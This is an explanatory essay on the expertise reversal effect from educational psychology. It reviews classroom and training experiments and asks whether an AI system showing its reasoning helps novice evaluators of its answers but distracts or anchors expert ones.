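# The expertise reversal effect and its bearing on displaying AI reasoning

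## What the expertise reversal effect is and why it bears on AI reasoning

The expertise reversal effect is a finding from educational psychology that guidance which improves results for people who know little about a task worsens them for people who know more. For example, a circuit diagram for a motor starter might have short explanations beside the components, such as what a contact does or why the motor keeps running after someone lets go of the start button. A beginner needs these explanations to follow the diagram. An electrician who has wired many such circuits understands it at a glance and works better without the explanations, because she would otherwise have to read past them or, worse, check them against what she already knows. Kalyuga, one of the researchers who established the effect, reviews the evidence in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored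 Instruction* (2007), including experiments in which trainees went from needing such explanations to working better without them as they learned to read wiring diagrams, and studies in geometry, chemistry and reading.

Many AI systems now show step-by-step reasoning with their answers, and their readers range from beginners to specialists. If the expertise reversal effect applies to AI reasoning as it does to classroom teaching, we can use it to predict which of those readers the reasoning will help.

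### Working memory, schemas and load

Researchers usually explain the effect with cognitive load theory. It has rivals, but it supplies most of the vocabulary.

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, and it can handle only a few new items at once. Long-term memory has no comparable limit. As people learn a subject, they build up schemas there, which are organised knowledge structures that let them treat many details as one unit. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (2018) gives the example that 25 × 25 × 4 is much easier for anyone who already knows what 25 × 4 is. The electrician likewise recognises a coil, two buttons and four contacts as one familiar kind of circuit, which takes up one place in working memory instead of the seven a beginner needs.

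Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a particular person's working memory. Kalyuga insists that load never depends on the material alone, since what counts as a single element depends on what the reader already knows. The theory divides load into two kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of what a person is trying to understand or do, relative to what they already know, and the task can't be done without it. Extraneous load is effort that doesn't help with the task, such as searching for the sentence that explains part of a diagram or taking in the same information twice. Both use the same limited working memory, so extraneous load can leave too little for the thinking that the task needs.

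On Kalyuga's account, novices and experts waste working memory in opposite ways. A novice without guidance has no schema to direct her, so she falls back on trial and error, which takes up much of it. An expert with full guidance already has a schema and spends effort reconciling it with the guidance. Experts can presumably ignore the guidance sometimes, but when researchers gave expert readers of Shakespeare a text with explanatory notes worked into it, the readers could not stop themselves from checking the notes against their own interpretations, as the Chartered College of Teaching describes.

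The theory's standard form of guidance is the worked example, a problem shown with every step of its solution. It saves a novice from having to search for the solution. Someone who can already solve that type of problem ends up comparing the steps with a procedure she would have used anyway. When an AI system writes out its reasoning, its answer resembles a worked example more than any other format psychologists have tested, though how closely is a separate question.

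### Full reversal and fading benefit

In their 2003 review of the effect, Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller described techniques that work well with inexperienced learners but lose their advantage with experienced ones and can even harm them. In a literal reversal, guidance helps novices and harms experts, but the literature has not always used the term that strictly. Kalyuga's 2007 summary of the effect includes studies in which experts did worse with guidance, a comparison in which it made no difference to them, and several in which they still gained, but less than novices did.

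The scores in this table are invented, to separate the two patterns that matter most.

| Invented scores out of 100 | Novices without guidance | Novices with guidance | Experts without guidance | Experts with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | 40 | 60 | 85 | 75 |
| Fading benefit | 40 | 60 | 85 | 85 |

In both rows, guidance raises the novices' scores by 20 points. In a full reversal, the strict form of the effect, it also lowers the experts' scores, here by 10 points, so the better format differs between the two groups. In a fading benefit, the experts score the same with or without guidance. The experts outscore the novices in both rows, even where guidance hurts them (75 against 60). The Chartered College of Teaching points out that, despite what the effect's name can suggest, experts usually do better than novices in every condition, even in full reversals.

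A common way of reporting results blurs the two patterns. Kalyuga, following a suggestion by the psychologist Richard Mayer, subtracts the effect size for experts from the effect size for novices (their gain from guidance, in standard deviations). With the raw points in the table, the difference is 20 − (−10) = 30 for the full reversal and 20 − 0 = 20 for the fading benefit. Both differences are positive, and in both cases a statistical test for an interaction, meaning a difference in how guidance affects the two groups, can be significant. So a significant interaction does not establish a full reversal, and neither does the finding that guidance narrowed the gap between novices and experts. A full reversal requires the experts' own change to be reliably below zero.

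A study may find no reliable loss among its experts only because it had too few of them to detect one. Several of the studies in Kalyuga's summary had fewer than twenty people at a given level of knowledge.

Under a full reversal, the manual's writer should leave the explanatory text out of the version for experts. If the benefit only fades, one version can serve everybody, because experts lose little more than the time they spend reading the text.

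### Who counts as an expert

"Expert" has a less demanding meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. Kalyuga means task expertise, the ability to perform one class of tasks fluently. People who have it typically skip intermediate steps and go quickly to a late stage of the solution. By that definition, a preschool child can be an expert at paper folding. In a series of experiments that Kalyuga ran with colleagues, the novices became the experts after several weeks of training on one narrow type of problem. In a geometry study, the experts were the high-school students who had scored in the upper half on a pretest. High-level professional expertise takes years and includes much more, though it normally includes fluency in the routine tasks of the field.

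A qualified professional can therefore be a novice at a given task. A cardiologist may be fluent with heart tracings but close to a beginner with photographs of moles. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), a study of explanations for an AI classifier, makes the same point, citing earlier research which found that experts handle familiar material faster and more accurately than novices but lose this advantage in unfamiliar domains. For this reason, the experimenters recruited a single group of people and varied how familiar the material was, instead of comparing people with different job titles.

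A study's result can therefore depend on how the researchers sort participants. Suppose the full reversal in the table is real, but the researchers sort people by job title, and half of their "experts" are novices at the task. Those novices gain 20 points from guidance and the real experts lose 10. The group gains 5 points on average, so the researchers wrongly report that guidance helps experts.

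Years of experience are an unreliable measure for the same reason. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of professionals working with AI, tested whether experience changes the relation between cognitive load and the quality of people's work. Cognitive load theory predicts that it should, because schemas reduce the intrinsic load of a task. But the association between intrinsic load and quality did not vary with experience (interaction coefficient −0.004, p = 0.93). Less experienced professionals did show a stronger positive association between using AI-generated content and the quality of the result, which at least fits the idea that support helps people more when they know less. The theory may be wrong about this kind of work, or years on the job may not track fluency at the particular task, which is the only thing the theory is about. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because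 it measured experience in years.

### What AI systems show, and to whom

Displayed reasoning is any step-by-step account that an AI system shows with its answer. One form is the chain of thought, which is text that a language model generates before its final answer. Developers use it because it makes models more capable, especially in mathematics, and companies then began to show it to users. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) lists DeepSeek R1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading products at the end of 2025, as systems that reveal their reasoning to varying extents. Such text contains self-checks, inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty. It is designed to improve the model's answer rather than to persuade a reader.

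A system can also write an explanation after it has reached its answer. It writes this explanation to justify the answer to a reader, so the text tends to be shorter and tidier, without the dead ends.

A system can also show a list of sub-questions with answers. If asked whether a contract is still in force, it might list when the contract began, how long the term was and whether either party gave notice. A reader can then check the start date without accepting the other answers. Displayed reasoning in any form may not reflect how the model produced the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that even a chain of thought can come after or alongside the computation that produces the answer, or carry only part of that computation.

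These forms take very different amounts of effort to read. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split the chains of thought of small open models from the Qwen3 family into steps, mostly on mathematics problems. Responses had dozens of steps, sometimes more than 100, with the models' extended "thinking" mode off, and hundreds, sometimes more than 1,000, with it on. They then restarted the model repeatedly from each point in the text to see how often it still reached the same answer. Few steps made a real difference, and the wording did not reliably show which ones did. In one geometry problem, two self-checks were worded almost alike, but the first left the model's chance of reaching its answer unchanged, while the second caught a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

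Language models had to pick out the important steps in that study, so their poor performance doesn't show that a good mathematician would do as badly. Still, a reader who wants to skip the redundant parts of a long chain of thought must first find them, and that effort is extraneous load.

An evaluator is someone who must decide whether to accept an AI answer. Instead of displaying its reasoning, the AI system can give the evaluator a bare prediction, which is the answer without reasons, with or without a confidence figure. By analogy with the wiring diagram, a novice evaluator who gets a bare prediction has almost nothing to judge it by, while an expert who gets a page of reasoning has to reconcile it with a solution she could have reached alone. The expert also faces a risk that the electrician does not, because the explanations on a wiring diagram are normally correct, whereas an AI system's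 argument may be wrong. An evaluator who reads the argument before forming her own view may be drawn toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

An early experiment gives some reason to take the analogy seriously. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), people worked with an artificial teammate, with or without explanations of how it made its decisions. Novices did better with the explanations, although the more complex ones overloaded them. Experts did worse with explanations than without. This looks like a full reversal, and the researchers attributed the experts' worse performance to the attention the explanations took up. But the participants were coordinating with a machine rather than judging whether its answer was right, and the explanations were descriptions of the teammate's decision-making, which are very different from a language model's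 prose.

Evidence that showing reasoning can do harm is more recent for language models. *Explaining Too Much?*, a paper from May 2026, reports that people performed worse when they saw full reasoning traces than when they saw the answer alone, if the traces came from an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with verbose intermediate output. Because this result is an average, it doesn't identify who did worse. Cognitive load theory suggests it may have been the people who already knew the task. Does the expertise reversal effect predict what happens when an AI system shows its reasoning, with the reasoning helping novice evaluators but distracting or anchoring expert ones?

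## Experiments on learners and the explanations offered for them

Researchers established the effect in experiments on learners, mostly apprentices and students. In a typical experiment, half the participants study a fully explained version of the material, half study a sparser version, and everyone takes the same test. The researchers make this comparison once with people who know little about the subject and again with people who know more. For someone reading an AI system's argument, it matters both how much the fuller explanation harmed the people who knew more and why. An expert's score might drop because the explanation overloaded her, bored her, or made her wrongly think she had understood. Each of these would affect her judgment of an AI answer differently.

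### Training people until the guidance hurts

Beginners and experts who are recruited separately for comparison usually differ in age, interest and general ability as well as in knowledge, so Kalyuga and his colleagues trained their own experts. They gave all the trainees the same intensive sessions and tested them before and after, with harder problems as the weeks went on.

*Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, 1998) began with electrical wiring diagrams. Some trainees studied a diagram with explanatory text embedded next to the parts it described, while others studied the diagram alone. At first, trainees with the text scored 1.67 standard deviations higher on a test of operation and troubleshooting, which puts their average above roughly 95% of the trainees without it. The gap narrowed after a round of training. After more training, the trainees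 with only the diagram did better on the tests and found their material easier to process.

Cognitive load theorists had already shown that placing text inside a diagram, as this experiment did, spares beginners the search for the part that each sentence describes. The format that the trainees outgrew was therefore the best one the theory offered beginners.

Kalyuga and colleagues followed this in 2000 with a study of spoken explanations. They gave inexperienced trade apprentices a diagram accompanied by written text, the same text read aloud, both, or neither. Speech worked better than writing, but not when the text was also on the screen, and the apprentices found the diagram alone the hardest to understand. After two training sessions, the spoken version no longer had an advantage. After a third, the researchers compared only the spoken version and the diagram alone, and the apprentices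 with the diagram alone did better.

A third set of experiments is closer to the case of displaying AI reasoning, because it used worked examples. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) gave inexperienced mechanical trade apprentices either worked examples to study or problems to solve. Those who studied examples did better on later tests and reported a lower mental load. Once the apprentices had more experience, solving problems prepared them better.

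Kalyuga gives effect sizes for all of these experiments in his 2007 review, along with one for a related experiment that compared worked examples with exploration. A positive number in the table means the people with more guidance did better.

| Guidance compared with its alternative | At the first stage | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the diagram or diagram alone, operation and troubleshooting test | 1.67 (17 people) | −0.44 (30 people) |
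| Text in the diagram or diagram alone, fault-finding test | 1.89 (17) | −0.88 (30) |
| Spoken explanation or diagram alone | 1.18 (30) | −0.62 (38) |
| Worked examples or problems, writing programs for relay circuits | 0.90 (24) | 0.23 (24) |
| Worked examples or problems, writing switching equations | −0.26 (24) | −0.75 (24) |
| Worked examples or exploration, writing switching equations | 0.69 (17) | −0.33 (17) |

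The diagram experiments show the pattern of a full reversal. The comparison of worked examples with problems is less clear than its summary suggests, because neither of its two experiments shows a reversal on its own. In the first, the benefit of examples faded with experience, helping beginners a lot and more experienced apprentices a little. In the second, the apprentices were already somewhat familiar with the task, so examples gave them no advantage at the start. After training, they did better with problems, at least on the more complex circuits. The reversal appears only across the two experiments, which used different tasks.

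The experiment with exploration does contain both halves. Its participants either studied worked examples or designed circuits on an interactive template and then wrote the equations for them. But only 17 people took part, and when so few are divided between two formats, the standard error of an effect size is roughly 0.5, so a result of −0.33 could easily be chance. With 30 people the standard error is nearer 0.4, so −0.88 is clearly below zero and −0.44 is in doubt. The other losses after training, −0.62 and −0.75, are borderline. Kalyuga chose the more conservative estimate where a paper gave too little data, so some of the true effects may be larger.

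The training method also has a weakness. In 2013, Rey and Fischer wrote in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* that nobody had tested the effect by inducing expertise experimentally. Kalyuga and his colleagues had trained novices into experts more than a decade earlier, but presumably the objection is that they trained everybody. A trainee at the last stage knows more than she did at the first, but she has also had more practice with the tests and is working on harder problems. A stricter experiment would train a random half of the participants, then give both halves the same material on the same day.

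### Changing the order instead of removing the help

Instruction for experts can still include worked examples. Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, taught series and parallel circuits to engineering students with either low or high prior knowledge. One group saw a worked example and then tried a similar problem. A second group tried the problem first and could consult the example if needed. A third group completed examples that left out more and more of the final steps.

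The students with less knowledge did 0.33 standard deviations better when the example came before the problem than when it came after. Compared with that example-first order, the more knowledgeable students did 0.37 better when the problem came first and 0.26 better with the incomplete examples. Each figure comes from about 60 students, so these are better estimates than the ones from the apprentices, but the effects are still modest and have wide margins of error. An expert who tries the problem first can use the example to check her work, or skip it if she succeeds at once.

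How quickly help is withdrawn also matters. In a 2005 dissertation, Reisslein had engineering freshmen move from examples to unaided problems slowly, quickly or immediately. Kalyuga reports that students with little prior knowledge did better with the slow transition than the fast one, with an effect size of 1.30. More knowledgeable students did worse with the slow transition, with an effect size of 0.47.

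### Notes and explanations in texts

Much of what people ask AI systems about lacks the right answers and fixed procedures of circuits and equations. Experiments with ordinary prose are therefore useful, although there are fewer of them.

Yeung, Jin and Sweller (1998), in *Cognitive load and learner expertise*, compared two versions of a text, one with the definition of each unfamiliar word directly above it and one with all the definitions in a glossary at the end. Fifth-graders understood the text better with the definitions above the words, by 0.30 standard deviations, while university students understood it better with the glossary, by 0.53. The researchers then repeated the comparison within the eighth grade. Students from remedial English classes did slightly better with the definitions above the words (0.13, too small to distinguish from zero with 56 students), while students with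 more knowledge did better with the glossary, again by 0.53.

Every reader in this work had notes of some kind, so it doesn't show that notes harm good readers, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. Readers will probably read a definition printed above a word whether they need it or not, but they use a glossary only when they look something up. The university students did worse when the help was hard to avoid, and there is no evidence that they would have done better with no help. In the wiring experiments, by contrast, the successful experts had no text at all.

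In a 1996 experiment, McNamara and colleagues gave students versions of a science text that differed in coherence, meaning how fully the text spells out the connections between its statements. A sparse version of a passage about the heart, for example, might state that a valve leaks and that the heart grows larger. A coherent version would add that the heart has to pump some of its blood twice, and that the extra work enlarges it. The researchers also measured what the students already knew and asked them several kinds of question afterwards.

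Students with little background knowledge did better with the coherent version on every type of question. Students with more knowledge did better with the sparse version when they had to solve a problem or draw an inference, but better with the coherent version when they only had to reproduce what the text stated. Kalyuga counts the experiment as an instance of the expertise reversal effect, although McNamara and colleagues explained the result quite differently. He could not calculate effect sizes from the data in their paper.

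### How large the effect is across studies

A single experiment with thirty apprentices can't settle whether experts do worse or only stop benefiting, but many such experiments together might. In Kalyuga's 2007 summary, 40 of the 48 effect sizes for more knowledgeable learners are negative, three are zero and five are positive. That is lopsided, even though some of the figures come from the same participants. The count probably overstates the case, because he was collecting studies associated with the effect. It also includes several comparisons in which the original researchers found no significant difference among their experts.

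Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis, which averages results across separate studies, in 2025. It covers 60 experimental studies with 176 effect sizes and 5,924 participants, according to Malamed's *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*, a summary for course designers. *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a summary for teachers from Learning and the Brain, gives the two main results. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support (d = 0.505, where d is the difference in standard deviations), while those with more prior knowledge did better with low support (d = −0.428).

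The average novice with high support outscored about 69% of the novices with low support. Among more knowledgeable learners, the average person with low support outscored about 67% of those with high support. On average, the classroom evidence supports a full reversal, not just a fading benefit. The effects are much smaller than those Kalyuga and his colleagues first found with wiring diagrams, where beginners gained more than 1.5 standard deviations.

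Malamed points out that helping novices has a stronger effect than withholding help from experts. The difference is small, though. In an audience split evenly between the two, giving everyone high support raises the average result by only about 0.04 standard deviations. An experimenter who tested such an audience without asking what its members knew would conclude that guidance makes no difference, when it had helped the novices and hurt the experts, both by a moderate amount.

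Learning and the Brain reports that the expertise reversal effect grows with students' age and is strongest in higher education, although there are few primary school studies for comparison. The effect is weaker in languages and the humanities. These trends give reason to expect the effect in adult professionals reading AI output, but less of it where their work consists of interpreting texts.

Both summaries also leave unclear how much knowledge learners need before help starts to hurt them, so a designer can't use the averages to decide when to remove it. Knowledge varies continuously, and each group of researchers drew the line between "high" and "low" at a different point. An eighth-grader in the knowledgeable group of the definitions experiment might count as a novice next to the university students.

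### Why guidance might hurt people who know more

Kalyuga and his colleagues favour redundancy as the explanation, and they used it to predict the effect before they ran the wiring experiments. On this account, an expert uses up working memory reconciling the guidance with the schema she already has. An intermediate learner can use her own knowledge for the familiar parts and the guidance for the rest.

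Redundancy in this sense is an overlap between the material and what a particular reader already remembers. Ordinary repetition, such as a caption that restates what a picture already makes plain, is a fault in the material itself, and an editor could remove it for everyone. Redundancy of the first kind would make an expert evaluator slower and more distracted when an AI system showed its reasoning, but it would not make her more inclined to agree with the system.

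McNamara and colleagues instead proposed an explanation based on active processing. A knowledgeable reader has to fill the gaps in a sparse text from what she knows, which connects the new material to her existing knowledge. She later needs those connections to solve problems that the text did not cover. If the text supplies every connection, she reads it smoothly and doesn't make them herself. A novice doesn't benefit from gaps because she lacks the knowledge to fill them.

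Andy Matuschak's notes on learning from text also quote an author who thinks that knowledgeable readers found the coherent text so easy that they mistook understanding its sentences for understanding the subject, without having worked out the details. An expert evaluator who reads a fluent AI argument this way would be too sure that she had checked it, rather than slowed or distracted by it. The notes mention a similar finding about outlines that readers see before a text. An outline consistent with the text helps memory more, while an inconsistent one helps inference much more.

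Other experiments changed what people did with a worked example instead of changing the example. Cooper and colleagues (2001) taught people to use spreadsheets and asked some of them to stop studying the worked procedure and imagine carrying it out. Beginners did worse when they imagined it, but people who already had the relevant knowledge did better, by 1.24 standard deviations in one comparison and 0.75 in another. This seems to strongly support active processing, since everyone had the same information and the experts gained by working with it in their heads. Kalyuga can also explain the result, on the grounds that studying the example again was redundant for the experts, while imagining gave them practice they could still use.

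A third explanation is that guidance conflicts with an expert's way of seeing the problem. Kalyuga takes the idea from Mayer, who noted in 1989 that prior knowledge can clash with the information in a lesson. Suppose a mechanic diagnoses faults by asking what would produce a particular noise, but her manual works through the engine part by part. She doesn't think in that order, so the manual isn't redundant for her, but she has to spend effort translating between two good methods.

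Redundancy and conflict can both overload working memory, but the two explanations make opposite predictions about which guidance is worst. The redundancy explanation predicts the most harm when guidance duplicates what the expert would have done anyway, while the conflict explanation predicts the most harm when guidance departs from it. The training experiments were not designed to separate the two. However, the trainees had learned their methods in the researchers' own sessions, so the guidance presumably had little to conflict with, and they still did worse with it. Conflict therefore seems unlikely to explain the harm to the trainees, though it may add to the harm among professionals with years of habits.

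The fourth explanation is motivation, which Learning and the Brain presents as one of the accounts in the 2025 meta-analysis. This explanation draws on self-determination theory, which holds that students are better motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Support makes a novice feel more competent, but it can make an expert feel that she has no say in how she works, and she may stop trying. Kalyuga accepts that motivation plays a part but considers it secondary. In his view, load that is badly matched to a person's knowledge causes the effect and also discourages her, which strengthens it.

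The best evidence for the motivational explanation comes from a seminar in which Nückles and colleagues had psychology students write a journal entry every week for a term. Some students received prompts suggesting ways to think about the material. In the first half of the term, these students used more learning strategies than the others and learned more. By the end, they were using fewer strategies than before, were less motivated, and did worse than the unprompted students, who had begun to use more strategies. In a second experiment, the researchers withdrew each prompt once a student was following it well, and these students learned substantially more than those whose prompts stayed in place.

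Nückles and colleagues took this as support for cognitive load theory, arguing that the prompts had become redundant and interfered with what the students were now inclined to do anyway. That is possible, but it is hard to believe that a few short, familiar instructions took up enough working memory to spoil a whole journal entry. More likely, students got tired of following them, as the drop in strategy use also suggests. However, motivation fell at the same time as performance, so it could have been a result of the students' difficulties instead of their cause.

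### What ratings of effort can settle

Many of these researchers asked participants how difficult the material was or how much mental effort it took. The ratings ought to help decide between the explanations. Experts should rate the guided version as harder if guidance overloads them, but the sparse version as more effortful if it makes them think.

The ratings mostly support the overload explanation. More experienced trainees found the bare wiring diagram easier than the diagram with text, and the ratings in the experiments with spoken explanations also fitted a cognitive load account. Kalyuga cites the wiring and glossary experiments against McNamara and colleagues, because in both, knowledgeable people reported a lower load with the sparser version. In the glossary experiments, the researchers also measured how long students spent on the definitions, and Kalyuga takes the times as further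 support. The times are also evidence against boredom in those experiments, because bored students would probably skim.

The wiring experiments are not quite comparable to McNamara's. A trained electrician can see at once what a circuit does from the diagram alone, but a reader who knows some biology will still find gaps in a biology text that lacks its connecting sentences. Removing text meant less work for the electricians and may well have meant more for McNamara's readers, so we can't infer from the ratings in the wiring experiments what her readers were doing.

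The pattern of answers in McNamara's experiment is also hard to reconcile with the redundancy explanation. Knowledgeable readers given the extra sentences remembered more of the text and did worse only on questions that required them to go beyond it. If the sentences had overloaded them, they should have remembered less as well. Active processing predicts the observed pattern, so there are probably at least two effects. Redundant guidance interferes with experts who are carrying out a familiar procedure, and complete guidance stops knowledgeable readers from thinking hard about an argument. Either effect could arise when someone judges an AI answer.

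A deeper problem is that the ratings don't separate cognitive load from motivation. Kalyuga's definition of cognitive load assumes a person who is fully committed to the task, and he adds that the effort people actually invest depends on their motivation. A student who reports that a lesson took little effort may have found it easy or given up on it. A low effort rating with a good score suggests that the material suited her, but with a poor score it can't distinguish boredom from the false sense of understanding in the active-processing account.

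### Where more knowledgeable people still gained

Some exceptions follow from the redundancy explanation. In 2006, Lee and colleagues used a computer simulation to teach middle-school students how gases behave. One version showed temperature, pressure and volume as words and numbers, and the other added icons, such as a burner for temperature. When students had to consider two of the quantities at a time, the icons helped those with little science knowledge by 1.60 standard deviations and hurt those with more by 1.39, the largest gap in Kalyuga's summary. When students had to consider all three at once, the icons helped both groups.

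The more knowledgeable students knew as much during the harder task as during the easier one, but they could not handle the harder task unaided, so the icons were no longer redundant. By the same reasoning, a specialist who does better without guidance on routine cases might want it on a difficult one, and a study of only routine cases would not show this.

In another experiment, though, more complex material made the reversal larger. Leahy and Sweller (2005) had primary-school students either study instructions for reading a bus timetable or imagine following them. They tested the same children as novices and again two weeks later, when the children had become relative experts. On the simpler material, studying had an advantage of 0.38 over imagining at first and a disadvantage of 0.37 later. On the more complex material, the figures were 0.71 and 0.80. The two results are compatible if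 the children knew enough by the second test to handle even the complex timetables, while three interacting quantities were still too difficult for Lee's students. The reversal depends on whether learners can manage the task with what they know, which the complexity of the material alone doesn't determine.

Other exceptions are harder to predict. Homer and Plass also added icons to chemistry simulations. Among high-school students, the icons helped only those with little prior knowledge, so the benefit faded as knowledge increased. Among middle-school students, they helped regardless of prior knowledge. Homer and Plass suggest that the younger students were still learning to interpret symbols in general, so knowing the chemistry was not enough. But Lee's students were also in middle school, and some of them did much worse with icons.

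In several studies the more knowledgeable students did well with every version of the material. Shapiro (1999) added interactive overviews to a hypertext on animals and ecology, which helped beginners considerably (1.17) and others a little (0.38). Ollerenshaw and colleagues (1997) taught students how a pump works. An animated simulation with labels was better than a labelled diagram for both groups, by 0.92 for those with little knowledge and by 0.41 for those with more. In both studies the more knowledgeable students could fill in what the sparser version left out, and the fuller version did not hinder them.

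The choice of test can also decide whether experts seem to do worse. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012), a review that covers professional skills as well as classrooms, describes studies in which medical students recalled specific cases better than experienced practitioners did. This doesn't mean the students were better doctors, since a practitioner who recognises the illness may have no reason to remember every detail that led her to it. When a study finds that guidance hurt experts, the importance of that result therefore depends partly on whether the test measured something experts need to be good at.

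Beginners cannot always use guidance either. Seufert (2003) gave students help with connecting a scientific text to its pictures, and sorted them into three levels of prior knowledge instead of two. The middle group gained a great deal from direct help (1.32), and the top group did slightly worse with it, though not significantly. The bottom group gained nothing because they lacked the basic concepts that the help relied on. Kalyuga treats the middle group as the novices, which is reasonable for his purposes but makes the effect look simpler than it is.

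## Three views of what displayed reasoning does for novices and experts

Unlike the learners in these experiments, an evaluator can't assume that her guidance is correct. There are three main views of what happens when she sees an AI system's reasoning instead of a bare prediction. On the reversal view, the classroom finding carries over, so displayed reasoning helps novices and hurts experts. On the verification view, only people who know the subject can check the reasoning, so experts use it to catch errors while it merely persuades novices. On the conditions view, the evaluator's knowledge matters less than the AI's accuracy, the format of the reasoning and when she sees it, so the classroom finding leaves the question mostly open.

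### The reversal view

Nobody seems to have argued at length for the reversal view in the case of language models. Researchers who mention the expertise reversal effect in this setting tend to use it as background. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), for instance, cites the effect but reports a study of people's conversations with AI systems in which cognitive load was not measured. The closest thing to a defence is in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, which concludes that for expert teammates, the burden of paying attention to explanations outweighed the benefit of the extra information. The rest of the argument is an inference from the experiments on learners.

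Suppose an AI system says that a tenant can refuse a rent increase. A novice who sees only this answer can either believe it or search a long lease without knowing what to look for. If the system also shows its reasoning, she reads that the clause on rent reviews requires two months' written notice and that the landlord gave only one. She can check these details against the lease and the landlord's letter. Someone with a schema for leases would have found them unaided, so the reasoning partly substitutes for the schema she lacks. This works only if the reasoning is short, because hundreds of steps of unedited chain of thought would fill the working memory it was supposed to free.

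A property lawyer recognises the situation from the clause and the date on the letter, so she has an answer before she reaches the AI's argument. To find out whether the argument contains anything new, she has to read it and match its steps to her own, which may come in a different order. This takes up working memory she could have used for whatever is unusual about this lease. She should therefore take longer, report higher cognitive load and miss more.

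The prediction that she will miss more holds only for leases of intermediate difficulty. If the lease is simple, she has working memory to spare and loses only time, so the benefit of the reasoning fades but doesn't fully reverse. If the lease is too complicated for her to handle alone, the reasoning is no longer redundant, as with the icons in Lee's harder chemistry task.

The learning experiment closest to an expert evaluator's situation is reported in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text* (Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler, 2009). The participants were 22 professional actors, directors, teachers and academics who had all recently worked with *Othello*. Half read a speech from the play without notes, and half read it with a modern English explanation under each line. On questions about the speech as a whole, readers with notes averaged 4.91 out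 of 12, while those without averaged 9.55. Readers with notes also rated the mental load higher, at 6.55 on a nine-point scale compared with 1.73 for those without. Only one of the 11 readers with notes found them helpful. Seven said they had compared the notes with their own understanding, and one described hesitating over each line to ask whether the note gave the reading they would have offered.

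Tenth-grade students who did not know the play scored 5.40 with the notes and 3.40 without them on the same questions. The experts with notes scored slightly lower than the students with notes, so the experts' scores probably don't reflect how well they understood *Othello*. Some experts called the notes frustrating, and they may have put less effort into their answers. The experiment is better evidence that experts cannot help checking guidance against their own judgment than it is of how much the checking hurts their performance. Oksa and colleagues also suggested that the notes might make experts doubt their own interpretations. Such doubt could lead an evaluator to abandon a correct judgment when the AI is wrong.

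Some evidence links wasted effort to poor results in AI-assisted work. In *Precision Proactivity*, extraneous load was much more strongly associated with low-quality work than intrinsic load was (coefficients of about −0.47 and −0.15). It is less clear that explanations add to the load. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) concludes that explanations take extra effort to process when they are too detailed or fit badly with how a clinician thinks, but it also cites an earlier experiment in which explanations made no significant difference to load. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people found optimisation problems less mentally demanding with explanations. When the explanations took the form of rules, for example, ratings of mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100. Practice may account for some of that drop,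 since the comparison was with a baseline phase without explanations.

Experts could also do worse with explanations for a reason other than load. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that experienced users tended to perform worse with explanations, though the difference was not statistically significant. Load did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the researchers suggested that the explanations had interrupted a smooth collaboration. Someone evaluating a contract has no such collaboration to interrupt, so if interruption rather than load explains the trend, there is less reason to expect a reversal when people judge answers.

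### The verification view

Orson Xu, who led a 2026 study of AI explanations in skin diagnosis, states the verification view in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI). He says an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows, while a less experienced user may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

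The general theory behind this comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). Fok and Weld wanted to know why explanations had so often failed to improve people's decisions. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their standard for success is complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

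In Fok and Weld's main example, a person has to decide whether to believe an AI system's claim that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the system gives only this answer, she must trust it blindly or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. She then needs to solve only the mazes where the path fails, so she and the system together can outperform either alone, even if the system is less accurate than she is. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science for which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick. For example, it is hard to colour a large map in three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each pair of neighbours.

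Unlike the drawn path, most explanations don't show whether the answer is right. A system that judges whether a film review is positive might highlight the phrases that influenced it most. The highlighted praise may be real, but the review can still end by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this kind of error "plausible but wrong", and they think it is common because AI systems often make mistakes for credible reasons. If the answer is right but the explanation is bad, the person may reject the answer or have to work the problem out from scratch.

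On this account, it matters little, at least for a single decision, whether the explanation faithfully reports how the system reached its answer, because a path drawn after guessing would be just as easy to check. But the content of the explanation matters a great deal. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is closest, a path to one exit proves almost nothing, and the person needs the shortest path to each. Much displayed reasoning probably has the same gap. A chain of thought can show that one diagnosis fits the symptoms without showing that the alternatives fit them less well.

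To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations allowed verification, and all five produced complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 produced it, and in those three the AI's recommendations and confidence scores had also been enough to produce it without explanations. The difference is impressive, but it rests on only five comparisons in which explanations allowed verification, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published.

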